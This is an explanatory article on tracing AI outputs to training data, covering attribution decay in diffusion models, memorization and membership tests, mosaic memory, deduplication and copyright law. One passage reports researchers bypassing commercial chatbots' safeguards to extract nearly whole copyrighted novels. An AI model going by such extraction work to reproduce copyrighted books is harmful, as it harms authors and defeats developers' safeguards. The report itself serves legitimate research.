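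Training from scratch is the most direct check because it doesn't involve an ensemble. It required 1,282 models, one for each of the 1,280 possible removals and one for each full set. The largest set checked this way had 1,024 handwritten digits (the researchers repeated the check with clothing), so all results for larger sets depend on the ensembles.

In most of the preprint's ensembles, each member trained on about half the data, so removing any unit switched off about half the members. This can change the generated image whichever unit is removed, especially if the members have learned different things. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) suggests that this effect depends on the amount of data. It compared pairs of models trained on separate sets of images and found that the two models removed the last traces of noise in very different directions with 1,000 images or fewer,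 but agreed much better with 10,000 or more.

Part of the decline in the radius may therefore come from the members becoming more alike. A small radius is still good evidence that a unit mattered little, because removing both the unit and half the ensemble barely changed the picture. A large radius is harder to interpret, since some of the change may not be due to the missing unit. The false attribution rate corrects for this, but the radius doesn't.

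Gifford's description of the method in MIT's announcement, "deleting all influences of the inputs", may be too strong for the art experiments. According to Dai and Gifford's preprint, the art ensembles worked on compressed pictures and used a separate network, taken from the image generator Stable Diffusion, to compress and restore them. This network had already been trained on a vast amount of data, which may have included some of the same art. Switching off ensemble members would not remove anything the network had learned from that art.

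For faces, the researchers also trained their own compression network on pictures outside the ensembles' training sets. The preprint lists no equivalent for art. The borrowed network probably didn't cause the overall decline, since the decline also appears in ensembles that worked directly on pixels, but it means the removal of an artist may have been incomplete.

### Redundancy or averaging?

Dai and Gifford conjecture that the features a model needs are spread redundantly through its training data. They point out that, if this is right, removing duplicates from the data might make outputs easier to attribute. Attribution decay might also occur in other kinds of model, since the redundancy is in the data. They did not vary the amount of redundancy to test the conjecture.

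Earlier work found that models with no training images in common often turn the same noise into nearly identical pictures, which fits the idea that no single image is indispensable. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) reports one such case, with 100,000 celebrity photographs in each training set.

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, studied why diffusion models trained on separate data produce similar pictures. They split a collection of faces into two sets of 30,000 and trained models of two designs on each. Starting from the same noise, models trained on different sets produced pictures that were closer to each other than to any training picture. A linear formula that uses only the average and covariance of the training pictures predicted much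 of the result. They also derived how, for models limited to such a formula, the difference between the outputs of models trained on separate sets shrinks as the sets grow.

The researchers then split the data unevenly, so that the two sets had different averages or different amounts of variation. Models trained on these sets agreed much less. So images can replace one another when they come from the same mixture, but replacing them with a different mixture changes the output.

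Averages suggest a way for attribution to decay without any duplicates. If $\bar{x}$ is the average of $N$ pictures, removing picture $x_i$ changes it by

$$\bar{x}_{-i}-\bar{x}=\frac{\bar{x}-x_i}{N-1}$$

Removing any one picture from a set of 50,000 moves the average by 1/49,999 of the distance between the original average and the removed picture. Nobody would notice the change, even though the average depends entirely on those pictures.

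The same reasoning applies to the test in which Dai and Gifford removed a fixed share of the data. They formed the 96 groups at random, and a larger random group resembles the whole collection more closely. As the training set grew from 256 to 8,192 images, each group grew from about 3 images to about 85 but remained about 1% of the data. In a simple average, the typical effect of removing a group would shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7. A group of images with something in common, such as every picture of a boat, would not come to resemble the whole collection as it grew.

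Real diffusion models do more than calculate averages, so both explanations could be partly right. Removing duplicates should increase the radius if the model depends on repeated features, but would change it little if each image contributes only slightly to an average. Measuring the radius before and after deduplication, with the number of images held constant, would help distinguish the two explanations.

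The shared noise also makes pictures more alike. Dai and Gifford generate each alternative with the same noise as the original, which is the right way to isolate the effect of a missing source. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) measured the noise's contribution in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*. Many diffusion models start from random noise and also add a little fresh noise at each step. Pairs of face pictures that received the same sequence of added noise had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical apart from overall scale, compared with 0.02 for pairs that received different sequences. Changing the starting noise made much less difference.

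Emmerling and colleagues got similar results with two models each trained on only 500 butterfly pictures, with no pictures in common. So replacing the whole of a small training set can leave a picture much the same, as long as the noise is the same. The training set still affected the picture, since both models had learned from butterflies.

### From 162,770 images to a billion

Dai and Gifford argue that attributing an output to a single unit is practically impossible for current commercial generators, some of which train on about a billion images, around 6,000 times as many as in their largest experiment. In the preprint, they extended their fitted line to 100 million images and predicted a radius too small to see. The prediction assumes that the line continues far beyond the data and that ordinary generators trained on captioned pictures from the web also follow it.

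There is reason to expect exceptions, since the power law describes average radii and individual pictures differ. Dai and Gifford cite earlier research in which commercial-scale models generated near-identical copies of training images about once in a million outputs. At that rate, a billion generated pictures would include about a thousand copies. Merger and Goldt's results suggest that copies are more likely for unusual subjects.

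The published experiments also don't cover the request that worries many artists most, a picture in the style of a named person. The text-prompt test used celebrity photographs, and the art ensembles generated pictures without prompts. A prompt that names an artist directs the model towards a small part of its training data, and much of that part may be the artist's own work. Removing that work could affect the picture more than removing a random artist's work from the training data of a general-purpose generator. The effect may be smaller for a famous artist, because the web also contains many copies and imitations by other people.

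Dai and Gifford point out that developers could choose to publish outputs with low attributability, so a published picture's small radius may not be typical of the model that produced it.

They also describe attribution decay as a form of privacy protection, since a generated face may not depend on any one person in the training data. This tends to hold but isn't guaranteed, and it doesn't protect a person whose photograph the model has memorized.

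### What the headlines left out

Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* (2026) reported that such proof is impossible and called the outputs "completely" unattributable. The article added that removing a work from the training data would not change an output, even one that looked exactly like that work. Dai and Gifford claim in their title only that outputs are "often" unattributable, and they name near-identical copies as an exception.

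Semafor gave the example of removing all of Picasso's work from the training data and still getting a picture that resembles a Picasso. The study did not test this. In *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, the artist and columnist Sarp Kerem Yavuz (2026) reports asking Dai about a similar case involving David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash*. Dai called such scenarios speculative but said that a model might still produce something like the painting if traces of it remained in the data. Parodies of the painting and photographs that include it could leave such traces.

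Paul Melcher, who has worked in image licensing for more than 20 years, makes a related criticism in Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*. He argues that a model can't reproduce a specific painting it has no information about, so a recognizable *Mona Lisa* must come from the training data somehow. Removing one file leaves reproductions, crops and descriptions of the painting in the data. Removing everything under an artist's name, as Dai and Gifford did, can also leave other people's copies. Testing whether the painting itself mattered would require removing all the related images together.

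Melcher goes too far in the other direction when he concludes that a trained model contains no information about which images produced an output, because an experiment that removes one unit at a time can't establish that. Dai and Gifford say their findings don't rule out attributing outputs to groups. They observe that researchers usually evaluate attribution methods by removing large amounts of influential data at once, which is why those methods can appear to work even when no single image has a noticeable effect.

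Whether the link fades depends on the size of the group considered. Dai told Yavuz that if every artist withdrew and a developer removed every piece of art, the model wouldn't exist. Treating the entire training set as one unit would make every output attributable, but the answer would be useless. Dai and Gifford found that the link fades for individual people and artists, so any useful unit that avoids this would have to be larger than one person or artist. They leave open whether such a unit exists. They also suggest that an unattributable output could help a developer deny having had access to a work, but that is a separate legal claim.

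No other group appears to have repeated the experiment on images or text. MIT calls it an open question whether attribution also decays in language models. Grosse and colleagues estimated that the influence on an output is spread over many training sequences, which is consistent with such decay, but they did not compare training sets of different sizes.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) comes somewhat closer, because it involved removing text and retraining. The researchers took four passages generated by models trained on books from Project Gutenberg. For each passage, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 training samples their method ranked most influential, at most 0.6% of the data, and retrained to see how much less likely the passage became. They concluded that stylistic influence is usually spread over several samples. Since they removed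 samples in groups, the experiment can't show how much any one sample mattered. Testing for attribution decay would mean removing samples one at a time from text collections of different sizes and comparing the largest change in each.

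## Can memorization tests and text matching detect a passage built from near-copies?

Few people who want to trace a piece of text can remove training data and retrain the model. Most rely on cheaper tests of three kinds, each designed with a single text in mind:

| Test | What the tester needs | What counts as a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The text and a way to prompt the model | The model produces the rest of the text from its beginning |
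| Membership inference | The text and the model's probabilities | The model's loss on the text is unusually low |
| Search | The training data, or a stand-in for them | The text shares a long enough run of words with a document |

When a passage exists in many slightly different versions, these tests can disagree about whether it was in the data.

### How the tests work

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual completion test. The tester splits a training example into two parts, often of 50 tokens each, and gives the model the first part. The model always picks its most likely next token, and the test is a hit if the output matches the second part exactly. Researchers call a hit "extraction" when they know the passage was in the training data.

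A single attempt can miss a passage that the model very nearly reproduces. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, the right token was the model's first choice 36 times in a row. The next one was only its second choice, so the output went off course and never recovered. When the researchers let the model draw at random from its 40 most likely tokens at each step, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p_z$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

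$$1-(1-p_z)^n$$

which is 83% for ten attempts. The same passage is therefore a miss on the standard test and a probable hit for someone who tries ten times. One wrong word still makes an attempt a miss, unless the tester decides beforehand how many differences to allow.

The result also depends on how the model generates text. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words in any order. These models reproduced training text more often when they filled in fewer words at each step.

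Membership inference tests whether a text was in the training data without having the model generate anything. The tester calculates the model's average loss on the text and treats a low loss as a sign that the model was trained on it. But models also predict clichés well, so testers often divide the loss by a second model's loss on the same text. Another version uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability, such as the bottom 20%.

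Researchers usually report how well such a test works as an AUC, short for area under the curve. Given $m$ texts $x_i$ from the training data and $n$ other texts $x'_j$, and a score $\alpha$ that should be lower for training texts, the AUC is the share of pairs that the test puts in the right order (ignoring ties):

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\alpha(x_i)<\alpha(x'_j)\bigr]$$

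Suppose a test should give training texts lower scores than other texts. Three training texts score 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95, and three other texts score 0.90, 1.00 and 1.05. The training text scores lower in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect test gives 1. The AUC is not the probability that a flagged text was in the training data.

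Some published results for these tests are unreliable. Liu and colleagues cite research that found systematic differences between the training texts and the comparison texts in existing evaluations. For example, if the comparison texts are all newer, a test can score well by detecting their age.

A search needs a rule for what counts as the same text. Most rules use n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens or words. To check whether test questions had leaked into the training data, the developers of Llama 3 looked for shared runs of 8 tokens, and the GPT-4 developers looked for shared runs of 50 characters. Searching for short runs turns up stock phrases, but searching for long ones can miss a near-duplicate, since changing one token in the middle of a 50-token passage leaves no shared run of more than about 25.

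### Ten near-copies of one passage

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested whether near-duplicates help a model memorize a passage. They were studying copyright traps, unique passages that authors hide in their work so that they can later use a membership test to check whether a developer trained on it. A trap may need up to 1,000 repetitions to work, but developers often delete repeated text before training.

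The researchers used a language model to generate 100 passages of 100 tokens and put ten copies of each into a public-domain book. One copy was always the original, and in the other nine they replaced a fixed number of tokens, usually at different positions each time. They fine-tuned CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the books, and then tested whether its loss distinguished the 100 originals from 100 similar passages it had never seen.

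| Copies in the book | AUC |
|---|---|
| The original only | 0.59 |
| The original and nine copies with 32 tokens changed | 0.68 |
| The original and nine copies with 4 tokens changed | 0.87 |
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |

Copies with four tokens changed helped the model memorize the original nearly as much as identical copies did. If altered copies had not helped, the AUC would have stayed at 0.59. The researchers call this effect mosaic memory because the model puts together what it learns from overlapping fragments.

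It is hard to tell from an AUC how much each near-copy contributes, partly because the AUC can't rise above 1. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, therefore measured near-copies in units of exact copies. They trained a model with one exact copy of each passage, then with two, up to ten, and recorded the AUC each time. They could then look up how many exact copies would have produced the same AUC as a set of near-copies. For example, if the original and nine near-copies produce the same AUC as 6.4 exact copies, the nine near-copies count as 5.4 exact copies, or 0.6 each.

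The newer experiments, published in *Nature Communications*, used 200 passages and four models from different developers, with between 1 and 3 billion parameters. A coin flip decided whether each passage went into the training data, so there was no systematic difference between the two groups for a test to exploit. With 10 of the 100 tokens replaced, a near-copy was worth between 0.60 and 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model. With 50 replaced it was still worth between 0.13 and 0.19. The researchers tried other changes on one of the models, GPT-Neo 1.3B:

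| Change to each near-copy | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20-token chunk | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between every 20-token chunk | 0.70 |
| Chunks reordered so that 10% of token pairs are in the wrong order | about 0.53 |
| Every token separated from the next by a random token | 0.21 |

The researchers also cut copies into 20-token chunks and scattered these separately through the training data. Each cut-up copy still increased memorization as much as 0.48 of an exact copy. The model could therefore memorize the passage better even when no document except the single original contained more than a fifth of it. Extraction tests gave similar results, so the effect isn't specific to membership inference.

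### Shared words matter more than shared meaning

Near-copies helped more because they shared tokens with the original than because they shared its meaning. When Shilov and colleagues replaced 10 tokens with words that fitted the context, a near-copy was worth 0.65. When they used random words, which often made the passage nonsensical, it was worth 0.54. Replacing 15 tokens with fitting words reduced it to 0.52, so replacing five more tokens mattered slightly more than whether the replacements made sense.

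Paraphrases of the passages by three language models did worse, each worth between 0.13 and 0.34. Those that kept more of the original's four-token runs were worth more. A copy with 15 random words in it was worth 0.43, more than any paraphrase.

Imperial College London's announcement of the research, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), therefore overstates the finding in describing "reworded" text as contributing nearly as much as exact copies. This is roughly true of lightly edited text, but not of the paraphrases in the experiment.

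The finding is about how models store wording, and they can still combine meanings across documents, as they did when they inferred that City 50337 was Paris. But a membership test measures the model's loss on particular words. If forty documents give the date of a lighthouse in forty different ways, the model may have learned the date well while its loss on each document looks ordinary.

Shilov and colleagues caution that they used small models and added the passages during a short period of extra training. Larger models that see near-duplicates throughout their training may rely more on meaning.

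### What deduplication leaves behind

Developers delete duplicates from training data to save computing time and reduce memorization. Shilov and colleagues looked for duplicates that remained in SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens. Its creators had already removed nearly half of the original data by deleting near-identical documents, but that method doesn't remove a passage that appears in many otherwise different documents.

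The researchers chose 100 sequences that each still appeared about 1,000 times. They searched 5% of the collection for near-duplicates and scaled up the counts. On average, each sequence had about 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. Some near-duplicates came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few details.

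In the experiments, near-copies within 14 edits contributed at least 0.6 times as much to memorization as exact copies. At that rate, 4,000 near-copies would contribute as much as 2,400 exact copies, more than the 1,000 exact copies do. This assumes that the rate measured with ten copies also holds for thousands, which the researchers did not test. The sequences were also far from typical, since the researchers picked them for being repeated so often, but more than 700,000 sequences in the collection appear at least 1,000 times.

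Some developers go further and delete any run of 50 tokens that appears more than once. The researchers estimate that this would still leave about 2,500 near-duplicates per sequence within 20 edits, and 6,000 within 30. Copies of a template with different names inserted every few lines may never share 50 tokens in a row. Matching shorter runs would catch more near-duplicates, but also delete more useful text and leave gaps in the documents.

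Near-duplicates also complicate research on memorization, because a study that counts only exact copies will underestimate how often the model saw a passage with near-copies. In 2024, Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of duplicated sequences in The Pile, another widely used training collection, had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four tokens replaced.

### Text that was never "in" the data

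A positive result was correct in the mosaic memory experiments because the original was always in the training data. But in the deletion experiment by Liu and colleagues, models could still complete up to 40% of the passages after every exact copy had been deleted.

The researchers also tried stricter rules, which counted a stretch of training text as a match if it shared a shorter run of tokens with a memorized passage. The strictest rule deleted every 50-token stretch that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a memorized passage. About 1% of the passages survived, or about 1,500 of the 151,598 that their main model had originally memorized.

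Under the stricter rules, fewer of the remaining passages were memorized text such as famous quotations, and more were predictable patterns. Models trained on different data could complete many of these patterns too. The researchers found no passage that a model seemed to have composed by creative generalization.

Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could create this mismatch on purpose. They fine-tuned models on altered versions of recent articles that shared no n-gram of the chosen length with the originals, and the models then completed the originals. They therefore recommend that developers who report overlap between training and test data also use measures other than shared n-grams.

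Both sides in a dispute can overstate what such tests prove. A developer who searches for an author's article and finds no match may be right that it was not in the data, even though the model can reproduce it. An author whose article the model reproduces has strong evidence that the article or something very close to it was in the data, but not that the developer used a particular file. The article may also have been in the data even if the model fails to reproduce it, because models memorize only part of what they train on.

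Someone with access to the training data still has to decide what counts as a match. *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025), a conference talk by the lead author of the deletion study, gives the hypothetical example of a writer whom a court has allowed to inspect ten trillion tokens of training data. The writer could search for exact strings, but would have to decide whether a paraphrase, a translation or a copy with different capital letters also counts.

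### Searching for the words of an output

The tests so far start with a text that somebody already suspects. Someone who has only an output can search the training data for its phrases. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data are public. For the largest model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

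OLMoTrace uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. Finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary, because the longest match always sits next to the place where the phrase would belong. The tool processes a response in four steps:

1. From each position in the response, it finds the longest run of tokens that appears word for word in the training data without crossing the end of a sentence. It drops runs that lie inside longer ones.
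2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest results, which are usually long or contain rare words. A 458-token response keeps 23 runs.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It ranks the documents by a keyword search that compares them with the whole prompt and response.

This takes about 4.5 seconds on average. The documents are often only moderately relevant. GPT-4o rated the top document 1.82 on average and the top five 1.50, on a scale from 0 to 3. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the output or as evidence that the output is true.

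A document that matches an output didn't necessarily cause it. If more than ten of the forty lighthouse documents gave the date in the same words, OLMoTrace would retrieve ten of them at random. Being retrieved wouldn't make those ten more likely than the rest to be the source.

Small changes can also hide a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts a match, so a long piece of copied code breaks into short runs that many programs contain. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on pieces of 7 tokens. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank, which measures how near the top of the results the right source appears, was 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower than the rival's.

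### Every phrase has a match

Other researchers measure how much of a text they can rebuild from existing phrases. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, define the uniqueness of a text $x$ at length $L$ as the share of its words that don't belong to any matching run of $L$ or more words. Their Creativity Index adds up this share over a range of lengths:

$$\text{Creativity Index}(x)=\sum_{n\ge L}\mathrm{uniq}(x,n)$$

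An invented sentence about Skerrow Point shows how this works: "On a clear night the light could be seen for miles and the keeper kept a diary of passing ships." Suppose a search finds these matches:

| Matching run | Words | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| On a clear night the light | 6 | A travel guide |
| the light could be seen for miles | 7 | 300 web pages |
| for miles and the keeper | 5 | A short story |
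| the keeper kept a diary | 5 | A museum website |
| a diary of passing ships | 5 | A local history |

Together these runs cover all 20 words, so the sentence's uniqueness at length 5 is 0. At length 6, only the first two runs are long enough to count. They cover 11 words and leave 9 of the 20 uncovered, so the uniqueness is 0.45. It is 0.65 at length 7 and 1 at length 8. The four values add up to 2.1.

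A checker that highlights every five-word match would mark the whole sentence as copied, even though no single matching run covers more than 7 of its 20 words. The longest run is a stock phrase that appears on 300 pages. None of the matches explains why the sentence puts the light and the diary together. A person who had read none of these documents could also have written the sentence.

In real texts, the matches are spread over many documents. Lu and colleagues searched 900 million web documents for matches to passages from language models and published novels, counting close paraphrases as matches. On average, they needed about 13 documents to cover half the words of a model's passage and about 41 for a novelist's. They had excluded documents that copied or quoted the novels, and the novelists had presumably read few of the 41, so documents that cover half a text are not necessarily its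 sources.

Human writing had a Creativity Index 66.2% higher on average than the models' writing, across novels, poems and speeches. The comparison used professional authors and famous speakers, and models that are now old. Some of the difference probably comes from style. The models' index was 30.1% lower after training on human preferences, but only 8.9% lower when matches in meaning also counted. Lu and colleagues suggest that this training teaches models certain phrasings that people like. They also point out that overlap doesn't prove a model memorized a particular document, since the same fragment may appear in several.

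### Common phrases and borrowed expression

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured how much of chatbots' output repeats existing text in ordinary use. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 everyday writing tasks, such as travel posts, tutorials and film reviews. The developers hadn't disclosed their training data, so the researchers searched ten terabytes of web text. On average, between 7% and 15% of the output, depending on the model, belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word online.

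Explanatory writing overlapped with web text at least three times as much as creative writing did, and encyclopedia articles overlapped by more than 27%. Only about 2.5% of the outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Some outputs matched web text almost completely because they contained several long passages from different sources.

A 50-character match can be a cliché or a distinctive piece of someone's writing. Aerni and colleagues give "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse" as an example of a generic match. Another match of about the same length, "they had to be very careful not to let the German", appears on only a handful of pages, so length alone can't separate the two kinds. Counting the independent documents that contain a phrase helps more, although a distinctive line can become common because many people quote it.

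Comparing a passage with what a writer could have produced without the source also helps. When the models wrote about real news events, their text overlapped with the web almost twice as much for events before the end of their training data as for later ones, so memorization contributed to the overlap. But articles about later events still matched older text, which suggests that stock phrasing contributed too.

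By comparison, at least half of the human texts written for the same kinds of task contained no 50-character match. Most of the exceptions were plagiarized. Of the 135 film reviews that overlapped with the web by at least 80%, 101 were copied from older reviews on the same site and 21 from reviews elsewhere.

Length thresholds can also miss a short borrowed phrase. "A slow white oar" is the only phrase in the lighthouse paragraph that came from one writer's imagination, but at four words and 16 characters, it is too short by itself for a five-word or 50-character search to find. OLMoTrace has no minimum length and favours rare words, so it would be more likely to highlight the phrase. It would also highlight unusual place names, which aren't a writer's creative expression.

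### When the source is a whole book

Some outputs have one identifiable source. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested many books, including *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Handmaid's Tale*. According to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), that study showed that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some books so thoroughly that researchers could recover them almost whole.

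Ahmed and colleagues then tried commercial chatbots, which have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. They measured how much of a book came out nearly word for word, counting only long continuous passages. In one run per model, they recovered these amounts of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
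| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of the other two models. They used different settings for each model and warn against ranking the models by these figures. They ran the experiments in August and September 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract eleven books in copyright, mainly ones that Llama was known to have memorized heavily, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. But they recovered at least 94% of two of these books, and of two in the public domain, from Claude. The results show that a commercial model can store a whole novel, but not how common this is. Whether such a model is itself a copy of the novel is a legal question.

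Chance can't explain matches this long. If a writer who had never seen a passage had an even chance of guessing each token, they would guess 50 in a row correctly about once in $10^{15}$ attempts, and a recovered chapter has thousands of tokens. Stock phrases can't explain them either, because the phrases would have to appear in the same order as in the book.

Even so, the match identifies the book, not the file the model learned it from. The training data may contain several complete copies of a popular novel, along with reviews, study guides and fan sites that quote it. Mosaic memory suggests that imperfect copies and excerpts can also strengthen the model's memorization of the novel.

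## How does copyright law treat small takings from many works?

Tracing a passage to its source doesn't settle whether anyone infringed the source's copyright. Copyright protects particular works, so a plaintiff must name a work and show what the defendant did with it. An AI developer may have used the same work in several ways, and the claim can be strong for one use and weak for another.

### Copying, storing and producing

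A developer copies works to train a model on them. The trained model may store some of them. When someone later uses the model, its output may copy one. Copyright law treats these as three separate acts, and each can infringe by itself.

In the lighthouse example, the developer copied the whole memoir to train on it, so the memoir's author can object to that copying even if none of the book ever appears in an output. In the output, the author can point to only four words, "a slow white oar". Recombination therefore weakens claims about outputs far more than claims about training.

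Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, most of which challenge training. (Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, has represented the defendants in *Bartz*, *Kadrey* and *Andersen*, but had no clients when the article appeared.) US courts may excuse unlicensed copying as fair use, a defence that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. These are six of the main cases:

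| Case | Acts in dispute | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (US) | Training; keeping pirated books | Training was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books was not (2025); settled for $1.5 billion |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* (US) | Training | Fair use, because the authors had too little evidence of market harm (2025) |
| *Andersen v. Stability AI* (US) | Training; the model as a copy | The judge let the claims go ahead (2024); no ruling on fair use by mid-2026 |
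| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (UK) | The model as a copy | The model is not a copy (2025); Getty appealed |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Germany) | The model as a copy; outputs | Both infringed (2025); OpenAI appealed |
| *Like Company v. Google* (EU) | Training; outputs | The court's adviser gave an opinion in November 2026; judgment still to come |

Higher courts could still change much of this. Lemley and Cooper note that only district courts, the lowest level of US federal court, have ruled on whether training is fair use. In the UK, Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Getty had dropped its claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK.

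*AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled after a judge found it had stored more than seven million pirated books. The settlement covered the company's past copying of books and left the authors free to sue over outputs.

### Proving copying in the United States

In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must prove ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original parts of the work. Lower courts split the copying requirement in two, asking whether the defendant copied from the work at all and, if so, whether they took enough protected expression for the copying to be unlawful.

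The first question matters because it is lawful to create the same thing independently. If two photographers happen to take nearly identical pictures of a lighthouse, each owns the copyright in their picture.

Witnesses rarely see copying happen, so plaintiffs usually prove it from access and similarity. In *Krofft v. McDonald's* (1977), a federal appeals court defined access as the defendant's opportunity to see or copy the work. Copying must also explain the similarities better than coincidence does. If the similarities are striking enough to rule out coincidence, the plaintiff needs no separate proof of access. The defendant need not have known they were copying. In 1976 a New York judge found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the Chiffons' hit "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord".

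The second question is whether the two works are substantially similar. Lemley and Cooper explain that courts test this in different ways. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, first compares the works objectively, then considers how an ordinary observer would respond. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, asked in a music case whether the defendant took too much of what pleases lay listeners. Neither court requires exact copying.

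Only protected expression counts in this comparison. *Feist* concerned a telephone directory that contained 1,309 listings identical to those in a rival's directory. The Supreme Court found no infringement, because names, towns and telephone numbers are facts and putting them in alphabetical order takes no originality. So copying many facts doesn't infringe copyright unless the copier also takes an original selection or arrangement of them.

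Copyright doesn't protect style by itself, but style is hard to separate from expression. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), a judge found that a film poster infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover, which showed the world as New Yorkers see it. Anyone could use that idea, but the poster also copied the layout and many details of the buildings. An AI picture that combines what a hundred of an artist's works have in common may take only the style, which is much less risky than reproducing the details of a single work.

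Some plaintiffs have tried to avoid the comparison by arguing that every output derives from every work in the training data. Lemley and Cooper report that courts have largely rejected this argument, in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* in 2024 and in *Justice v. Uncharted Labs*, a case about a music generator, in May 2026. A derivative work, such as a translation or a film adaptation, infringes only if it is substantially similar to the protected expression in the original.

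Claims about particular outputs have been more successful. In 2025 a New York judge refused to dismiss authors' claims about some of ChatGPT's outputs, including a detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. Such a summary plainly has one main source, even if it shares few exact phrases with the novel.

### When a taking is too small

Copying only a trivial amount, which lawyers call a de minimis taking, doesn't infringe copyright. Lemley and Cooper explain that courts consider how noticeable the copied material is as well as how much of it there is. In one case, the court found the copying trivial even though a film showed a whole pinball machine, including its artwork, in the background of a scene. But defendants who argue that their copying was trivial usually lose, according to a study that Lemley and Cooper cite.

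Small pieces taken from the same work can add up to infringement. Courts use the term "fragmented literal similarity" when someone copies another author's exact words in scattered pieces without copying the overall structure. *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998) concerned a quiz book about the sitcom *Seinfeld*. Its 643 questions drew on 84 episodes, each with its own copyright, so the book took only a few fragments from each one. The Second Circuit treated the series as a single work and found that the fragments together were enough to infringe.

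The judges contrasted this book with an imaginary quiz book that asks a few questions about each of 84 unrelated programmes, and thought it would be wrong to treat the two alike. The imaginary book is much closer to an AI output that recombines many sources.

Appeals courts disagree about whether the exception for trivial takings applies to sound recordings. *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005) concerned a two-second guitar riff that hip-hop producers had lowered in pitch and looped. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee and three other states, held that anyone who samples a recording needs a licence, however short the sample. In *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016), the Ninth Circuit openly disagreed and applied the exception to a 0.23-second horn sound in Madonna's "Vogue".

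The disagreement may matter little for AI music. US copyright in a recording covers only the actual recorded sounds, so anyone may imitate them by making new ones. A generator that blends hundreds of recordings into a new sound would probably not infringe any of them under either ruling, unless a court decides that the output contains the recorded sounds. The underlying songs have their own copyright, to which the ordinary tests apply.

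### The European tests

In the European Union, the leading case on short extracts is *Infopaq* (2009). A Danish company scanned newspaper articles for its customers' search terms and printed each term with the five words on either side, 11 words in all. The Court of Justice held that single words aren't protected, but that an 11-word extract can be if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. It left the Danish courts to decide whether these extracts met that test.

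The Court also considered customers with many search terms. Several extracts from one article could together reconstruct longer passages, which are more likely to be original. Like the American judges in the *Seinfeld* case, the Court added up pieces of the same work.

The memoir's author might have a slightly better chance under *Infopaq* than in the United States, where the Copyright Office refuses to register short phrases. "A slow white oar" is an original choice and combination of words, but four words leave little room for creativity.

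In *Pelham* (2019), two German producers had looped about two seconds of Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall" in a new track. The Court of Justice held that the rights of whoever produced a recording cover even a very short sample, unless the new track modifies it so much that listeners can't recognize it. These rights protect the investment in a recording, so they apply whether or not the two seconds are original.

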